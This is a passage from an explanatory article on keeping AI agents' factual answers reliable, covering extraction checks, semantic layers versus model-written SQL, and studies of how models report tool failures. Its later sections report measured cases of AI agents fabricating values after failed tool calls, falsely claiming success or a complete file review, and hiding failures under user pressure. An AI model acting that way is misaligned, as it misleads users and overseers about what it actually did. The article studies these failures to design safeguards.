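Without any checks, 16 of the 20 sets of extracted values gave exactly the right test decisions and 3 differed only by rounding. In the last set, Qwen-plus had copied accelerations in metres per second squared but labelled them as multiples of gravity, which made every level almost ten times too high. The program would have run on these values without reporting an error.

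### Quoting the source

A common remedy is to have the model quote the words that support each value and have code check the quotation, as with the airline's policy. This catches invented values, but not real values put in the wrong field. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) calls these misplaced values "phantom metrics" and adds a second check for them.

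Wu and colleagues encountered an example of this. According to the records, the panels' response must not exceed 65 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Qwen-plus repeatedly entered 65 g as the threshold for aborting the test too, though the records give no abort threshold. In two versions of the text, it supported this entry with a real sentence containing "65 g", so the general quote check accepted it. Only a special rule for that field, which required the quotation to mention aborting, removed the false threshold.

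Quote checks also discard correct values. Wu and colleagues' checks emptied 61 fields, but 53 of them had held correct values, usually with an abbreviated or incomplete quotation. That loss may be acceptable if a person fills the gaps, since a blank is easier to see than a wrong number.

The checks don't catch omissions. When Wu and colleagues deleted one of the three directions of shaking from the extracted values, the quotations for the other two were still genuine, so the values passed. If the source is a scanned form, the model has to point to a place on the page instead of quoting text. The best system Zhang and colleagues tested scored 84.9% for giving the right value with the right page, but 46.4% for giving it with the right spot on the page. That system belongs to LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark.

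### Extracting twice

A second model that reads the same source without seeing the first model's answers can catch an omission, because its list will be longer. Wu and colleagues planted 16 errors in values that the program used. When support from either the quote check or the second model was enough to accept a value, two errors got through, both omissions. Requiring the two models to agree stopped all 16 errors and none of the 23 correct sets of values.

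This result is encouraging, but the test was easy for double extraction. Wu and colleagues planted the errors in one model's output and compared it with the other's, so the two models could not share a planted mistake. Models do share some mistakes when they extract from real documents. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 values from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. The models gave the same answer 342 times, and 27 of those answers, about 8%, were incomplete by a strict standard that didn't allow leaving out the range of a measurement. Both models were wrong on another 15 values.

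Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and accurate models do so more often. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

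If code can read a second source for the same values, checking against that source is better than having a second model read the first one. Wu and colleagues also compared the extracted values with files from the measuring equipment. Those files show abort lines at about 82 g and 130 g, which would contradict the 65 g that Qwen-plus had entered even if other models agreed with it.

### Asking a person

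People also make many extraction errors. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) cites a review in which a single human reviewer typically got 15% to over 40% of the values wrong. Many disagreements between the paper's own reviewers arose because they understood a category differently, so a builder should define each field before asking a person or model to fill it in.

A person who checks a model's work usually does better than a person working alone. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (2025), people who read eye patients' charts were 82.3% accurate unaided and 97.1% accurate with a model's help. On the hardest items, the model alone scored 92.6% and the assisted readers scored 95.6%, so most of the gain came from the model.

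Some errors remain after people check a model's work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), people verified data that older Claude models had extracted for medical reviews. Vivekanantha and colleagues give the accuracy of this method as 91%. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed model-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A reviewer will probably do better when asked one specific question, such as whether $47,000 is the amount of this payment, than when asked to approve a whole page.

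The person who wrote the text can often answer that question best, unless she benefits from a particular answer, like an airline customer who claims to be ill. The writer's confirmation would be even less reliable in fraud screening.

### When two sources agree

An agent that researches a question on the web can instead count the sources that support each claim. In *How to make an AI research agent label facts vs inferences*, hexisteme (2026) proposes having a model extract claims from web pages and then having code label them. The code labels a claim FACT if at least two independent sources support it or if it comes from an official data service, and INFERENCE otherwise. The same evidence always produces the same label, and confident wording from the model can't turn a guess into a FACT.

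hexisteme explains that one blog quoting another counts as a single source, but a comment in the published code defines independent sources as distinct domains (different website names). Two blogs usually have different domains, so if one copies a mistake from the other, the code counts two sources and labels the mistake FACT every time it runs.

Copying is common among professional publishers too. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They consider this a minimum because their sample left out most of the full collection. They labelled 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news-agency story, and in 40, the outlets had the same owner. Others shared licensed articles or had reprinted the same press release. All of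 these would pass a test that counts domains. Another 27 pairs were false matches, mostly caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices.

Having a model do the count doesn't help much. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of these claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none once a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one story, but somebody has to know that to write the note.

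Code can find plain reprints by comparing texts and keep only one from each group. In a test with claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, this cut the share of lies that phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. The text comparison caught 92% of reprints that had lost their first line and their ending, but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A further test, which looks for names that the earlier article doesn't contain, caught most of the reworded copies. That test recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that derived from the same source. Neither test can detect outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately.

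Shared errors can reveal copying when the wording doesn't. *Data Fusion* (2015) observes that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and there are ten equally common wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they will both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and will give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. If one copies the other, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Copying therefore makes a shared right answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared wrong answer 50 times as likely. Code needs to identify the wrong answers to use this difference, so the method estimates the right answers and the copying together.

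A method of this kind can still fail. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) examined 20 mistakes that one made on flight data. In seven of them, more than half of the websites gave the wrong value, and the airline's own site was in the minority. Code that needs a departure time should therefore use the airline's own data regardless of how many websites disagree, as hexisteme's exception for official services allows.

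Where no such authority exists, a model could trace each report to its origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model judge to do this, and to pass a claim only if its sources lead back to at least two separate origins. This checks the right thing, but a model again decides the label. To avoid that, the record can store only what code can establish, which is that two domains carry a claim and how similar their texts are, and reserve the word "fact" for values from a source with the authority to settle them.

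## Fetching facts with queries the model writes

Once a record exists, the agent has to get facts out of it, and for many business questions a model writes the database query. The database returns exactly what the query specifies, so if the model writes the wrong query, the agent can get a wrong fact from an accurate record.

### One question, two numbers

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested agents on a payments database and traced one question in detail: what would the card scheme NexPay charge on average for a credit transaction of 50 euros? The database lists fee rules, and each rule has a field, `is_credit`, that shows whether it covers credit transactions. In some rules this field is empty, which SQL, the standard language for database queries, calls NULL. Two queries that differ in a single condition give different averages:

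```
is_credit = true                         gives 0.353053
is_credit IS NULL OR is_credit = true    gives 0.352294
```

In this database, an empty field means the rule applies to every transaction, so the lower figure is right. The other query leaves out the rules with an empty field. Both queries run without an error, and their results differ by only 0.2%, so nobody would notice the mistake from the number. An agent given only the tables and their columns gave the wrong figure, and so did an agent with the database's manual in its prompt, although the manual explains what an empty field means.

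*Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.2 writes the SQL. It lists mishandled empty fields, faulty filters and faulty joins among the common errors that "can silently invalidate results". (A join combines rows from two tables that share a value, such as a policy number.) The agent investigates when a result looks wrong, such as when a query returns no rows, but a fee that is 0.2% too high doesn't look wrong. If a user asks about growth without giving dates and ignores the agent's follow-up question, the agent may assume the last 7 or 30 days, which also affects the growth figure.

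A tool with a fixed query leaves the model less to choose, but the model still fills in the arguments. If an airline customer has two bookings and the model looks up the wrong one, the code will return the correct cabin and booking time for a trip she isn't asking about. Code can attach the route and date to whatever it returns, so she can see which trip the answer is about.

### How a semantic layer works

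A semantic layer takes most of the query out of the model's hands. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, defines it as a formal mapping between business concepts, such as revenue, and the tables of a database. In the version sold by the software company dbt Labs, which dbt Labs' *About MetricFlow* describes, the work goes like this:

1. People describe each table and the keys that link it to other tables.
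2. People define metrics, such as total premiums, and dimensions to break them down by, such as policy holder.
3. The model reads the user's question and picks the metrics and dimensions that match it.
4. An engine called MetricFlow finds a path between the tables and writes the SQL.

For the NexPay question, someone would define once that an empty field matches every transaction, and code would add that condition to every query about fees. The model would still have to pick the right metric and specify NexPay, credit and 50 euros.

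The model therefore chooses which number the system calculates, and code determines how. The result also depends on the people who write the definitions. Some columns in Ye's database use an empty list instead of an empty field to mean "applies to everything", a convention missing from the manual. Ye had to decide how to read those lists, and the opposite reading changes the answers to 87 of 97 related questions.

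### dbt Labs' benchmark

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the two approaches on 11 questions about an insurance database, running each question 20 times. They work for dbt Labs, so they were testing their employer's product. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, date from early 2026. In one condition, the model wrote SQL from a prompt that described every table, which wouldn't be practical for a large database. In the other, it used the semantic layer.

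| Correct answers | SQL, Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer, Sonnet 4.6 | Layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables, 8 questions the layer covers | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Original tables, 3 questions it doesn't cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Original tables, all 11 questions | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| With three added data models, all 11 questions | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

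The layer scored 72.7% on the original tables, answering 8 of 11 questions correctly. It scored 0% on the other three because they required joining more than three tables, which is MetricFlow's limit according to dbt Labs' documentation. No choice of metric could express these questions, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

According to Ganz and Perigaud, when the layer fails, it returns an error message, whereas model-written SQL returns a plausible but incorrect answer. The error is safer because code can detect it and send the question to an analyst, while a wrong number may go unnoticed and end up in a report to the board. But the layer couldn't answer the three questions it didn't cover, all of which GPT-5.3 Codex answered correctly in every run.

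To cover the three questions, Ganz and Perigaud added three data models, which here are new tables that join some of the existing ones. These helped both approaches. The score for model-written SQL rose by 25.5 percentage points with Sonnet and 19.6 with Codex. The layer still led by 8.2 and 15.9 points, so adding the tables improved accuracy more than replacing model-written SQL with the layer did.

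The scores in the last row are also inflated, because Ganz and Perigaud had a language model build the fewest new tables that would let the layer answer all 11 test questions. A company can't prepare its tables for questions it hasn't seen. Running each question 20 times measures how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't make up for having only 11 questions.

### Whether the layer can return a wrong number

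In Ganz and Perigaud's preliminary comparison of more models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 87.2% to 87.5% when it used the layer to answer questions the layer covers, at all four settings for reasoning effort. This gives reason to doubt their claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data".

dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort*, the public results page for this comparison, puts the number of runs at five per setting. With eight covered questions, that makes 40 answers, of which 87.5% is 35. The five misses would fit a single question that Opus got wrong every time, though other patterns would fit too. Neither the post nor the commentary on the results page explains whether Opus ended up with error messages or wrong numbers. The same goes for Sonnet's 98.2% in the main test, which works out at 4 misses in 220.

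The post is wrong about something whether the misses were error messages or wrong numbers. It also claims that the layer correctly answers every question it can answer. If the misses were error messages, that claim is false, because the layer could answer these questions. If they were wrong numbers, the layer does return wrong data without warning.

The design can't rule this out in any case. Ganz and Perigaud promise a correct query only if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. If a user asks about claims and the model picks premiums, MetricFlow will write a correct query for premiums.

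An agent that uses the layer may also bypass it. dbt Labs' *Answering Natural Language Questions with dbt*, a set of instructions for agents, tells them to try the semantic layer first, then other methods, including SQL, and to "exhaust options" before giving up. An agent that follows this advice will sometimes answer from SQL it wrote, with the risks the layer was meant to remove.

### Cube and Bodo

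Two other vendors have published results that seem to support semantic layers, but the model had a different task in their tests than in dbt's.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 99 questions about a retail database. With only a description of the tables, the models got 45.5% to 50.5% right. Adding what the paper calls a semantic layer raised this to 67.7% to 68.7%. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer.

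That "layer" was a document of about 9,000 characters pasted into the prompt, and the models still wrote all the SQL. The experiment measured the value of written definitions, not of having code write the query. The definitions clearly helped. Without them, models often added up daily stock counts as if they were deliveries and got totals about 1,000 times too high. They also counted "last quarter" back from today, although the data ended in 2009.

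Rumiantsau and Fokeev call the improvement a lower bound on what a layer that compiles queries could achieve, but acknowledge that they didn't test one. Such a layer could achieve less, because it also refuses questions that a model could have answered, as dbt's did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, also graded the answers. Because it graded both conditions, any bias in its grading should affect the improvement less than the absolute scores.

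In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) reports that a system from the company Bodo answered dbt's 11 questions correctly in all 220 runs, without the three added data models. The model, DeepSeek Pro, writes queries in PyDough, a small language that code translates into SQL. A PyDough query follows links between things, such as from a policy to its premium. Bodo's software works out these links in advance from the tables and their contents, and a model writes a description of each column. For each question, the system generates three final candidate queries and runs them, and a model judge chooses among them if their results disagree.

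The 100% score shows that builders can sometimes do without tables made by hand, but it doesn't show which part of the system produced the result. Each question took about 11 model calls, and Muller-Molina gives no score for DeepSeek Pro writing ordinary SQL with as many attempts. The post also compares the result with a best score of 98.2% for dbt, although dbt reports 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Bodo ran the queries on a local copy of the database because dbt's setup requires an account.

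Muller-Molina overstates the protection in arguing that the model can't get a join wrong because it never writes one. The model still chooses which links to follow, and across the 20 runs it sometimes took different routes to the same answer. A link the software inferred wrongly would also affect every query that used it.

### Tests by people who don't sell a semantic layer

Ye's experiment comes closest to an independent test of having code write the query, though Ye published the data in the repository of the software library being tested. Ye wrote definitions for the payments database from its manual before running any of the models. Fixed queries built from these definitions gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. Models that looked up the same definitions but wrote their own SQL got between 61% (GLM-5.3-flash) and 95% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of these questions right.

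So with the strongest model, fixed queries raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. That may overstate their benefit, because Ye used text patterns to match each question to a query and fill in its details. In a real semantic layer, a model would do this and make some mistakes. Another 148 questions went a step beyond the definitions, for instance by asking what would happen under a different fee. The fixed queries couldn't answer any of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 56% right.

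Ye's comparison of two ways to supply definitions is useful even to builders who have no semantic layer. Some questions required six particular conditions in the SQL. With the whole manual in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol included all six in only 4% of its queries. When it could look up one definition at a time, it included them in 98%. Putting a rule in a long prompt evidently does little to ensure that the model applies it.

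Anthropic (2026) reports that its data team's agents answer business questions with about 95% accuracy. Their instructions require them to try the semantic layer first. When the team had a model write the metric definitions from tables and old queries, the results were worse than with a smaller set written by people. The generated definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities the team wanted to remove. Bodo's automatic approach may have avoided this problem because its test database was small, whereas a company's database may hold dozens of tables that all seem to contain revenue.

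In Anthropic's experience, the most common wrong answers come from filters the model writes itself to select a standard group, such as all users except known fraudulent ones. The layer should therefore define these groups as well as the metrics. Anthropic still has no robust way to catch an answer that is wrong but plausible.

### When the layer has no answer

No semantic layer covers every question, so a builder has to decide whether the agent should refuse the rest or fall back on SQL the model writes.

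On dbt's three uncovered questions, Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct SQL in 70% of the runs. Over 60 runs, falling back would have produced 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones, while refusing would have produced neither. Falling back is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (0.7 ÷ 0.3). That is probably true for a quick look at a trend, but probably not for figures that go to an auditor. Ganz and Perigaud make much the same distinction. With GPT-5.3 Codex, which got all 60 right, falling back would have been better than refusing for any purpose. But a builder rarely knows the model's accuracy on uncovered questions, since these tend to be the ones that nobody anticipated.

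A refusal is more dependable if permissions enforce it. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's agent for staff who aren't analysts. Its account can read only the semantic layer's output and the curated tables behind it, and it tells the user when a question needs other data. The agent can't use unvetted tables even if the model ignores its instructions, but the model can still write its own query on a curated table and get a filter wrong. Peng and Zhao therefore track what share of queries go through the layer. When the share drops, it's usually because the agent's instructions are out of date or because people have started asking questions the layer doesn't cover. The team can use these questions to decide what to define next.

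If the agent falls back, the user needs to know. Every answer from Anthropic's main analytics agent ends with a footer that gives the source (the semantic layer, a curated table or a raw table), how recent the data is, and who owns it. In the template that Anthropic published, the model writes this footer, so the label could be wrong. Code should write the label instead, because it can detect which route a query took. It can also print the query's filters. A footer reading "model-written query, only rules with `is_credit = true`" could at least help someone who knows the fee table notice that the NexPay figure is wrong.

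## What models report when a tool fails or work is incomplete

Even when a system retrieves the right fact, the person who asked usually sees only the model's account of it. A bank customer who asks for her balance reads a sentence the model wrote, not the database row. That account needs its own safeguards, above all when a tool has returned nothing usable or the model hasn't finished the work.

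### A tool that reports success but returns no value

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 questions that each ask for an exact value only a tool can supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The accounts, flights and patients are fictional, so the model can't know the answer from training. The model must call the tool, which returns the same unusable result however often the model retries.

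A tool result has a status, such as "ok" or "error", and a payload, which is the content. In two of the eight failure types, the status is "error". The other six are *unsignalled failures*, where the status indicates success but the payload contains no usable value.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into four groups. An honest report says that the tool failed. A hedged answer gives a value with a warning, while a fabrication gives a value without one. An unfaithful refusal invents a reason for not answering, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the tool exists to access them. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest. They left out 336 questions that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, where such a refusal could be true, and analysed the other 688.

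Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Its system prompt resembled those that companies deploy and told it to base its answer on the value from the tool. Under this prompt, 14.10% of its answers were dishonest, nearly all of them fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers | How code could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | Check the format of the value |
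| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% | Check the format of the value |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% | Check the date and the value |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% | Check that the field exists |
| No data | 8.1% | Check for an empty result |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% | Check that the field exists |
| A server error, with status "error" | 0.0% | The tool has already reported it |
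| A timeout, with status "error" | 0.0% | The tool has already reported it |

The overall rate averages equal numbers of each type of failure, so a company's own rate will depend on how its tools tend to fail. It also combines minor and serious errors. "The current balance is #Zx!!" and an invented balance of $4,182.30 both count as fabrications, the first because the model passes on garbled content as the answer. A customer would notice that the first is wrong but might spend money based on the second. Redacted and garbled values give the model something to repeat, which may partly explain their high rates.

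Without any instruction about tool output, the rate was still 10.17%, so the deployment prompt wasn't the only cause. Sethi and colleagues also tested the default prompts of three popular agent frameworks and found rates of 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI, though they used a simpler procedure for the last two. They read the prompts of nine frameworks in all, and none included instructions for handling a failed call or an unusable payload.

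Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI, also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Only one person checked the judge's labels, and reviewed only 30 answers. That person agreed with the judge on 94.4% of the answers to questions within the tool's purpose.

### Two remedies for one corrupted balance

Suppose the account service returns this for ACCT-88213-K:

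```
{"status": "ok", "data": {"value": "#Zx!!"}}
```

One remedy is for code to check the payload before the model sees it. A balance has to be a number with two decimal places, and "#Zx!!" isn't, so the code passes on a different result:

```
{"status": "error", "message": "The account service returned an unreadable balance."}
```

If code checks a tool's results and reports failures, the model doesn't have to work out that something went wrong. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, already provides for part of this. If a tool declares a schema for its output, its results must conform to it, and the application that receives them should check that they do. The builder also has to report failures as tool errors. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, the model can read a tool error, which code reports by setting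 `isError: true`, but never receives a protocol error.

Sethi and colleagues suggest converting unsignalled failures into reported errors. They didn't test this, but the 0.0% rate for reported errors is a good reason to expect it to work.

The tested remedy leaves the payload unchanged and adds an instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model must write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and the instruction lists what counts as a failure, including redacted and unreadable values. Given the corrupted balance, the model should write FAILED and explain that it couldn't read the balance. The instruction cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse.

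Telling the model to verify the payload, without naming an alternative to answering, worked less well. Depending on the wording, 4.51% or 6.54% of answers were dishonest. The status line was also less effective inside the frameworks' own prompts. With CrewAI's, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the domains that Sethi and colleagues held back for testing.

The model, rather than code, decides whether the status line says the retrieval succeeded, but code can still use the line. When the model wrote FAILED, the answer below was an honest report more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases, so a missing line should count as a failure. Every tool in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score, and nobody knows how often the model would write FAILED above a correct balance.

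The two remedies can be combined, with code checking anything that has a fixed format and the model's declaration covering payloads that don't, such as a page of text. If either reports a failure, code can send the customer a fixed message instead of the model's explanation, which was sometimes false even when the model had correctly declared FAILED. Neither remedy would catch a well-formed balance that belongs to another customer.

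### Misreporting a failure in plain sight

Even when a tool reports an error, a model may not answer honestly if the user pushes for something else. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Some requests were neutral, and others pressured the model by stressing urgency, hinting at an expected answer, forcing a choice or asking it to conceal the failure. People labelled all 3,600 responses.

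With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success, such as having verified a page that never loaded. Among the three models tested first, forced-choice requests produced false claims in 85.0% of responses. Requests to conceal the failure also produced many, while neutral requests, urgency and expected answers produced almost none. This fits with Sethi and colleagues, who found no false claims (0.0%) when users asked plain questions. But the tasks differed between the kinds of request, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

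An instruction to be transparent about failures lowered the rate to 9.3%. Requiring four labelled fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34.0% with the ordinary prompt to 0.0% with the four fields, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 25.0% to 2.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, started at only 6.0%, so more capable models aren't necessarily more honest here.

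Like the OK/FAILED line, the four fields give the model an explicit way to report failure, and the two experiments ended at almost the same rate. Neither experiment included working tools. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment, so they can't say whether the fields would make a model doubt good results.

### Half the rows and a confident total

Both experiments gave the model something plainly unusable. An incomplete result is harder to recognize. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had four agents carry out 30 tasks with real files and databases while injecting nine types of fault. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was $48,750.

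Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tool returned partial data, the average rate was 38.3%. Sethi and colleagues found a rate of only 3.5% for truncated results, but their truncation removed the requested value, so there was nothing to report, while the partial data here still contained plausible numbers to add up.

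Kaynar and colleagues found more fabrication after visible denials than Sethi and colleagues did. Kaynar's agents fabricated after 15.3% of refused permissions and 13.2% of missing logins. They had longer tasks and other places to look for data, which gave them more opportunities to produce a wrong answer.

One of their experiments comes close to testing whether having code report the failure helps. They kept the task and the faulty tool the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when it returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable. Correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%, because agents that knew about the problem could look elsewhere. Fabrication fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B.

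Instructing agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication after refused permissions from 15% to 6%, but left it at about 40% when results were partial. If an agent doesn't detect that rows are missing, it has no reason to treat its total as invented. Making agents act without first writing out their reasoning, which saves time and money, raised the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%.

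Code that checks the finished answer can also miss partial data. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recomputes sums and averages. With a stronger model also supervising the agent, it reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. The $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so recomputing it finds no error. However, the database can count all the rows that match a query, so a tool can return that count along with the rows, and code can report an error if the count differs from the number of rows returned.

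### Answers that never used the tool

Models also misreport when the tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool, and on another 250 that did not. In the tasks that required a tool, each tool returned a value different from the one a model might remember. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully in 86.33% of those tasks.

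It failed mostly by not calling the tool at all (11.80% of tasks). It ignored the result in 1.74% and added invented details in 0.13%. Weaker models ignored results much more often, up to 30.43% for Llama 3.1 8B. Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid tool calls on these tasks, yet in some answers they gave plausible values and named a tool as the source.

Code can determine exactly whether a model skipped a tool call by checking the log. It is harder to check whether an answer uses the tool's result, because a faithful paraphrase may not contain the expected text. Soni's rule-based check and two model judges labelled every response, and both judges overruled the rule in 8.4% of cases.

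### Claiming to have read every file

An agent can also stop early even when its tools work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, over 1,140 runs.

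Code checked whether agents had read the required files by searching the output of their tools for lines that occur in only one file. One such line was enough to count a file as read. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs.

A model judge then compared each incomplete review with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of these reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that it had left files unread. The share of incomplete runs with one of these misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The judge's verdicts were stable when the researchers repeated the judging.

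The false claims concealed real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as a service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed more (76.8%), but their users knew to look further.

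Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but raised the share of them that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, and that matters more to a user than the share, which Smyth and colleagues stress.

These rates come from only five scenarios and probably don't apply to easier work. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, had similar results on a smaller scale. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Admissions of incomplete work are therefore fairly credible, but claims of completion need checking.

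### Letting code state the coverage

The measurement that Smyth and colleagues used for research can also go into a product. Code knows which files the agent had to review and which ones its tools returned, so it can write the coverage statement and attach it to the report:

```
Files opened: 214 of 240
Not opened: lemma_017, lemma_031, and 24 others
```

The list of required files has to exist before the run starts, or an agent could narrow it to match the work it did. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which proposes machine-checkable records for claims about agents, also requires a fixed set so that omissions can be seen.

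Such a statement is exact, but it doesn't show whether the 26 unopened files were relevant, so a reader may worry about them for nothing. It can also reassure a reader too much, since agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file. Counting lines would help reveal partial reading, but not a defect that an agent sees and fails to mention. Even when all the evidence for a defect had passed through an agent's tools, the agent reported it only 83.2% of the time.

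### Fixed wording for the facts

Code can also write the reply itself. Parlant's *Canned Responses*, the documentation of a framework for customer-facing agents, describes how this works. The model drafts a reply, the software finds prepared templates that resemble the draft, code fills in values from the tools, and the model picks the best match. In strict mode, the customer can receive only a prepared response. For a balance, the template might be:

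```
Your current balance is {{account_balance}}
```

If no tool has supplied `account_balance`, the software never offers the template that prints it, so the model can't invent a balance to put there. But if the tool passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance, the template will print it, so the payload still needs checking first.

Parlant describes prepared responses as "completely eliminating" the risk of hallucinated output, which overstates what they do. In its example, a customer asks whether an item is in stock, and the templates include "Yep, we have it" and an apology that the last ones have just sold. Neither contains a value from a tool, so the model chooses which answer the customer gets and can choose the wrong one. A builder can avoid this by having the stock tool return the whole sentence, which Parlant allows. Parlant also offers "generative" fields, which the model fills in, and any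 of these can contain hallucinated output.

Templates make the conversation stiffer. Somebody has to write one for every situation worth answering, and when none fits, the customer gets a standard message saying so. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a study of a nutrition chatbot, found that the chatbot's templates were consistent and safe but lacked the fluidity of human dialogue. The researchers had Llama 3 8B rephrase them, but ambiguous messages caused problems, and they had to add instructions for each type of message.

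*FormBharo* (2026), a voice agent that helps people in rural India fill in forms, gives the model a similarly narrow job. Rules choose the next question, and the model only phrases it or ends the call. Five models responded accurately 97% to 100% of the time with correct inputs, and 95% to 98% of the time with inputs from the system's own speech recognition and extraction. A badly phrased question does little harm because the caller can ask again, but the same error rate would be a concern for account balances.

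A less restrictive approach is to protect only the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the model write freely but attach to each number the identifier of a value in the record. The program that displays the reply compares the number with that value and marks it as verified if they match. It shows other numbers without the mark or with a warning. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified", because only the display program can add it.

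The builder decides how close a match has to be. If the record gives the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.7%, a reply of 6% passes when the policy allows rounding to whole numbers and fails when it requires exact equality. If the model often omits the identifiers, many correct numbers will appear unverified. The check also doesn't cover the words around the number. A model could attach the right identifier to 5.7% but describe it as inflation, and the check would still mark the number as verified.

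### Summaries that return as facts

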